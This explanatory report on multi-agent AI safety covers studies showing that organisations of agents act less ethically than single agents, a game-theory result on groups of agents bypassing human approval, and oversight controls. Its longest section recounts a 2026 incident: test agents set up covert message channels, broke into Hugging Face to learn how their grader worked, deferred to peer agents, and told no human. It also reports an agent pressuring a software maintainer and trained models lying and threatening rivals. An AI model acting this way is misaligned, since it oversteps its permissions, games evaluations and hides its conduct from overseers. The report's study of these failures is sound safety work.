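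With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations' proposals scored higher for business value, but the single agent's scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which receive a perfect ethics score and were more common when the agent worked alone. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Crowdworkers, rather than ethicists, rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which were which, and they also preferred the single agent's, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

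The other two tasks were to write programs that the researchers could score by running them. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories were more popular. The single agent's program usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines. The organisations' programs usually relied on the model alone and recommended more misinformation. The second program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Most of the cheapest policies came from organisations, and those policies also missed the most cases.

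Shen and colleagues examined the transcripts and identified the division of work as one cause. An agent that only had to produce financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was ethical, and ethical limits tended to disappear when nobody wrote them into its brief. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always reasoned explicitly about ethics.

Agents in these organisations that raised ethical concerns also got no reply, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them. In one of the news runs, an agent devised a method that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the request without mentioning the difference. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests. The researchers suggest that having a reviewer may even make agents less careful, because each can leave the problem to another.

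The ethics gap was much smaller with a newer model, except on the news task:

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

These gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1. On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better by the same amount alone and in an organisation, so the gap didn't change. Sonnet 4 had a large gap, like Opus 4.1. The researchers found no general gap for two GPT models, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

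Teams don't always have this problem, and newer models may have less of it. A developer would have to test the whole team to find out, because one agent behaving well doesn't show that the team will. Reorganising the team may not help much. Across 90 organisations of different shapes and sizes, structure made little difference, and simple forms of review didn't close the gap.

### Agents that wait alone but act together

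A team can also be harder to correct than any of its members. An agent is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. One standard argument is that an agent unsure whether its plan is good has a reason to ask a human before acting, since the human will usually stop a bad plan and allow a good one. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that this reason can disappear when a second agent is involved.

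Their example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a human marketing manager. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager to decide, or cancel it. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, in arbitrary units, but is very unsure of both figures. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly.

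The table gives the payoff that the first agent expects:

| First agent's choice | Second agent cancels | Second agent waits | Second agent launches |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Launch without asking | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Wait for the manager | **0.49** | 0.39 | −0.18 |

If the second campaign is cancelled, the first agent prefers to wait, so it is corrigible on its own. In the other two columns, it does better by launching. If it waits, the manager might run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money, and launching first prevents this.

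The second agent is also corrigible on its own, and it would wait if the first did. But the first launches, so the second expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting, and it launches too. By their own estimates, both agents do worse than if both had waited, when they would have expected 0.39 and 0.40.

The problem doesn't arise if the value of the two actions together is the sum of their separate values, because each agent then adds the same amount, and has the same reason to wait, whatever the other does. A small departure from that sum can be enough to cause the problem. With the uncertainty and human error in this example, an agent waits only if it expects its action to add between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects to add 0.40 will wait. If the two actions are worth an extra 0.15 when combined, the same agent expects to add 0.55 when the other acts, so it acts without asking.

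This is a mathematical argument about agents that calculate their expected payoffs, and it isn't evidence that language models behave this way. The agents also choose at the same time and can't talk to each other, though talking might help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of two countries' cyber-defence agents, which get 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both act. An agent that acts while the other waits gets 4, so each would wait if it could trust the other to do the same. In the advertising example, trust isn't enough, because the first agent launches even when it knows the second is waiting.

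The agents also need the power to act without permission. If only the manager's account can launch a campaign, neither agent can launch one before the other does.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a related requirement that any subagent an agent creates must also obey a command to shut down. This stops an agent from escaping correction by delegating, but a group of corrigible agents isn't necessarily corrigible, as the advertising agents show.

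### Who answers for a team of agents

Claudius offered to hire a security guard for $10 an hour. When someone told it that it had no authority to do so, it replied that the offer "would need CEO approval anyway". The CEO was another agent, so no person would have been responsible for the decision.

Reid and colleagues discuss agents in charge of other agents in an August 2026 report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report lists controls that organisations can choose from according to the risk. It doesn't prescribe particular measures and isn't government policy. Some of the main controls apply when a single organisation runs all the agents.

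An organisation can give each agent its own lasting identity and link it to a named person who oversees its setup and behaviour. It can also decide in advance who is accountable for what, since looking for a culprit afterwards may not work when harm results from several actions that were each reasonable. A manager agent can't take on this accountability because nobody can punish it or make it answer for what it did.

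An agent that delegates work should pass on only the permissions the task needs, and never more than it has. The system should check those permissions again at every sensitive action, because a request from a manager agent doesn't prove that any person authorised it. When someone stops an orchestrator, its subagents should stop too, and time limits can shut down any that keep running.

Automatic rules can handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, while a person decides on those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have serious effects. Reviewers need the power to pause the agents and undo their work. They also need a limit on how much they have to review. If requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down or the organisation should add reviewers.

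Reid and colleagues also suggest slipping known errors into the work to see whether reviewers catch them. This is a better test than asking reviewers how well they are doing, because *Looks Fine to Me* found little relationship between confidence and success.

In Anthropic's shop, Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. But it could agree to a contract or offer someone a job without that check, and in both cases an employee happened to notice. Requiring a person to approve every agreement would have covered both, although that person would still have needed to know the law on onions to spot the problem with the contract.

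## The Hugging Face incident and deference between agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working alone on a cybersecurity test found each other and together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They divided up the work and took assignments from other agents that had no authority over them. Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but very few held back.

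### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to build a working attack that uses it. OpenAI wanted to measure the full abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, so it switched off the monitoring and filters it uses in its products and ran the models with reduced refusals. The system that now checks agents' reasoning for misconduct wasn't running either.

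Some security tools were still on, and one raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving each other messages on an internal service, but decided the run didn't have to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI cleared the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had been using. Two days later the agents had a new message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

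The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model. The agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

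Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved. It announced this the next day and said it had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

### A mistake the agents shared

The agents that contacted each other usually had tasks they couldn't solve. Within hours they worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without doing it. They could have submitted those answers and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained the wrong way.

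METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. So hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist. Their agreement was no evidence that the grader was real, because they had all relied on the same paper.

### An orchestrator that nobody appointed

One agent with little budget left passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the second agent.

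When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, most of the others changed course. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined the attack. METR had a language model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| :- | :- |
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
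| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To help peers | 21 |

Most agents expected to gain something themselves, but some also treated the other agents' behaviour as permission. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents could have more than one reason, and METR didn't have time to check carefully how the reasons were sorted.

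### The objections that agents did make

METR found one agent that refused to join because it recognised the attack as malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

A third agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it had itself found the login details that helped start the attack.

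The agents had developed vetoes and holds to avoid interfering with each other's work, and they sometimes followed them strictly. But they almost never used them to question whether the work should happen at all. Asking for objections could also be a formality. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and took the silence as consent.

No agent told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and some saw no way to report and didn't look for one. Others reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

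A large group might seem likely to contain at least one whistleblower. If each of the 700 attackers had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it is:

0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100

Either each agent's chance of objecting was far below 1%, or the agents didn't decide independently. Both are plausible for agents that mostly ran on the same model and read the same messages. Adding more copies of an agent is a poor way to make an objection more likely.

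### How subagent training could teach deference

Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training models to work as subagents played an important role in making them defer to other agents. Training could have this effect because a subagent gets its task in a message from another agent, often can't see the user's request or check why the lead wants something done, and tends to be rewarded for cooperating. The model may then learn, more broadly than its developer intended, to treat messages from other agents as legitimate instructions and the group's success as its own. This does little harm when only the lead can assign work, but any agent could assign work on the message board.

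OpenAI's published evidence is mostly about contact between agents. The company trains its frontier models to communicate through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed past training, it found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this. OpenAI thinks the behaviour generalised from training with the tool. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised contact stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

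That better explains why agents might look for each other than why they would obey. A researcher suggested to METR that training to collaborate might have led agents to treat requests on the board as instructions, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The best evidence of deference comes from agents that put their own tasks at risk for the group. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, or ended their runs early so that others could learn about the grader. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but another agent pressed it to honour its commitment. It appears to have done so, though METR couldn't confirm this.

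Even these cases are ambiguous. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer and had little to lose. The agent that invented one of the experiments called off its own version because the risk to its task was too great.

### Were the agents already inclined to cheat?

The rival explanation is that the board brought together agents that were already misbehaving. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 on the board were far from a random sample. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

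OpenAI's figures support this. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks were about 47 times as likely to come up:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the research model. In one case, a model that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it instead and earned a reward. An agent trained this way can look for shortcuts without encouragement from other agents.

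The two explanations can both be true. An inclination to cheat better explains why agents reached the board, while deference better explains why they did work there that couldn't help them. To separate them, someone would have to put agents that hadn't started cheating in contact with a group that had, then compare them with similar agents left alone. METR couldn't run tests on the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

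### Mythos 5 and the spread of misconduct

Anthropic's agents have also made unsanctioned contact. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that during a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into real software by pressuring the volunteer who maintained the software. Instances of Mythos 5 also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created.

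Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI case, but it suggests that the cause isn't specific to one company. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, though this is unconfirmed. If subagent training explains both cases, developers can change that training. It would be more worrying if models had learned, from being rewarded for results, that recruiting other agents is generally useful.

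Misconduct can spread directly, when one agent persuades another or sets an example. Anderson cites an experiment that found such spread easy to prevent at present, but notes that realistic conditions may be hard to simulate. Misconduct can also spread through a shared environment, even if the agents aren't active at the same time. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal service. Stopping the original agents wouldn't have prevented this, because the material was still there.

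### Overseers from a different model family

METR's investigation shows why the choice of model for an overseer might matter. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another Sol agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the attacker had approval from the message board. The second reviewer had made the same mistake as the agents it was reviewing, treating the message board as a legitimate authority.

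METR's experience fits Anderson's advice to use monitors from a different model family but doesn't test it, since METR doesn't report giving the same transcripts to another company's model. A monitor from the same company can also catch a lot. In preliminary tests, the review system in OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. That system was off during the incident, so the first improvement would have been to run any such monitor.

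Using a model from another family also has drawbacks. A company might have to show a competitor's model the private reasoning of an unreleased system, or run an open model itself and accept weaker judgement. Reading everything is expensive. METR used about $400,000 in credits to analyse some 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or roughly $300 per transcript. Routine monitoring could cost much less than a detailed investigation, but many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a monitor would have to read them while the agents were still working.

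Someone also has to act on the alerts. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but staff had already received an alert in June and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rules say staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### Training agents to obey and to object

An orchestrator needs subagents that carry out reasonable instructions without demanding a justification for each one, but refuse illegitimate instructions. Training that rewards only the finished task favours compliance over refusal, because a subagent that stops to object usually finishes less.

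Training agents to resist each other can cause different problems. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Opus 4.8. Anderson warns that agents that hold too firmly to their own goals may also resist correction by people. Adding a grader that penalises misconduct doesn't remove the problem, because a model can earn the same reward by hiding what it does.

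It may help to train agents to distinguish between senders instead of making them more or less obedient in general. OpenAI plans to train its models to be more robust to messages from unverified channels. But agents also need to know whether a sender has the right to give orders. The agents on the board eventually began signing messages to prevent impersonation, and a valid signature showed only which agent had sent the message. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

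A subagent's brief could therefore state which agent may give it instructions, which limits no agent can lift, and how to reach a person. The agent that discovered evidence of the break-in lacked instructions for reaching a person, and reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Developers could test for both kinds of failure by sending a subagent an unusual but legitimate request from its lead and an improper one from a peer. They should also send an improper request from the lead, because a subagent that checks only the sender would carry it out.
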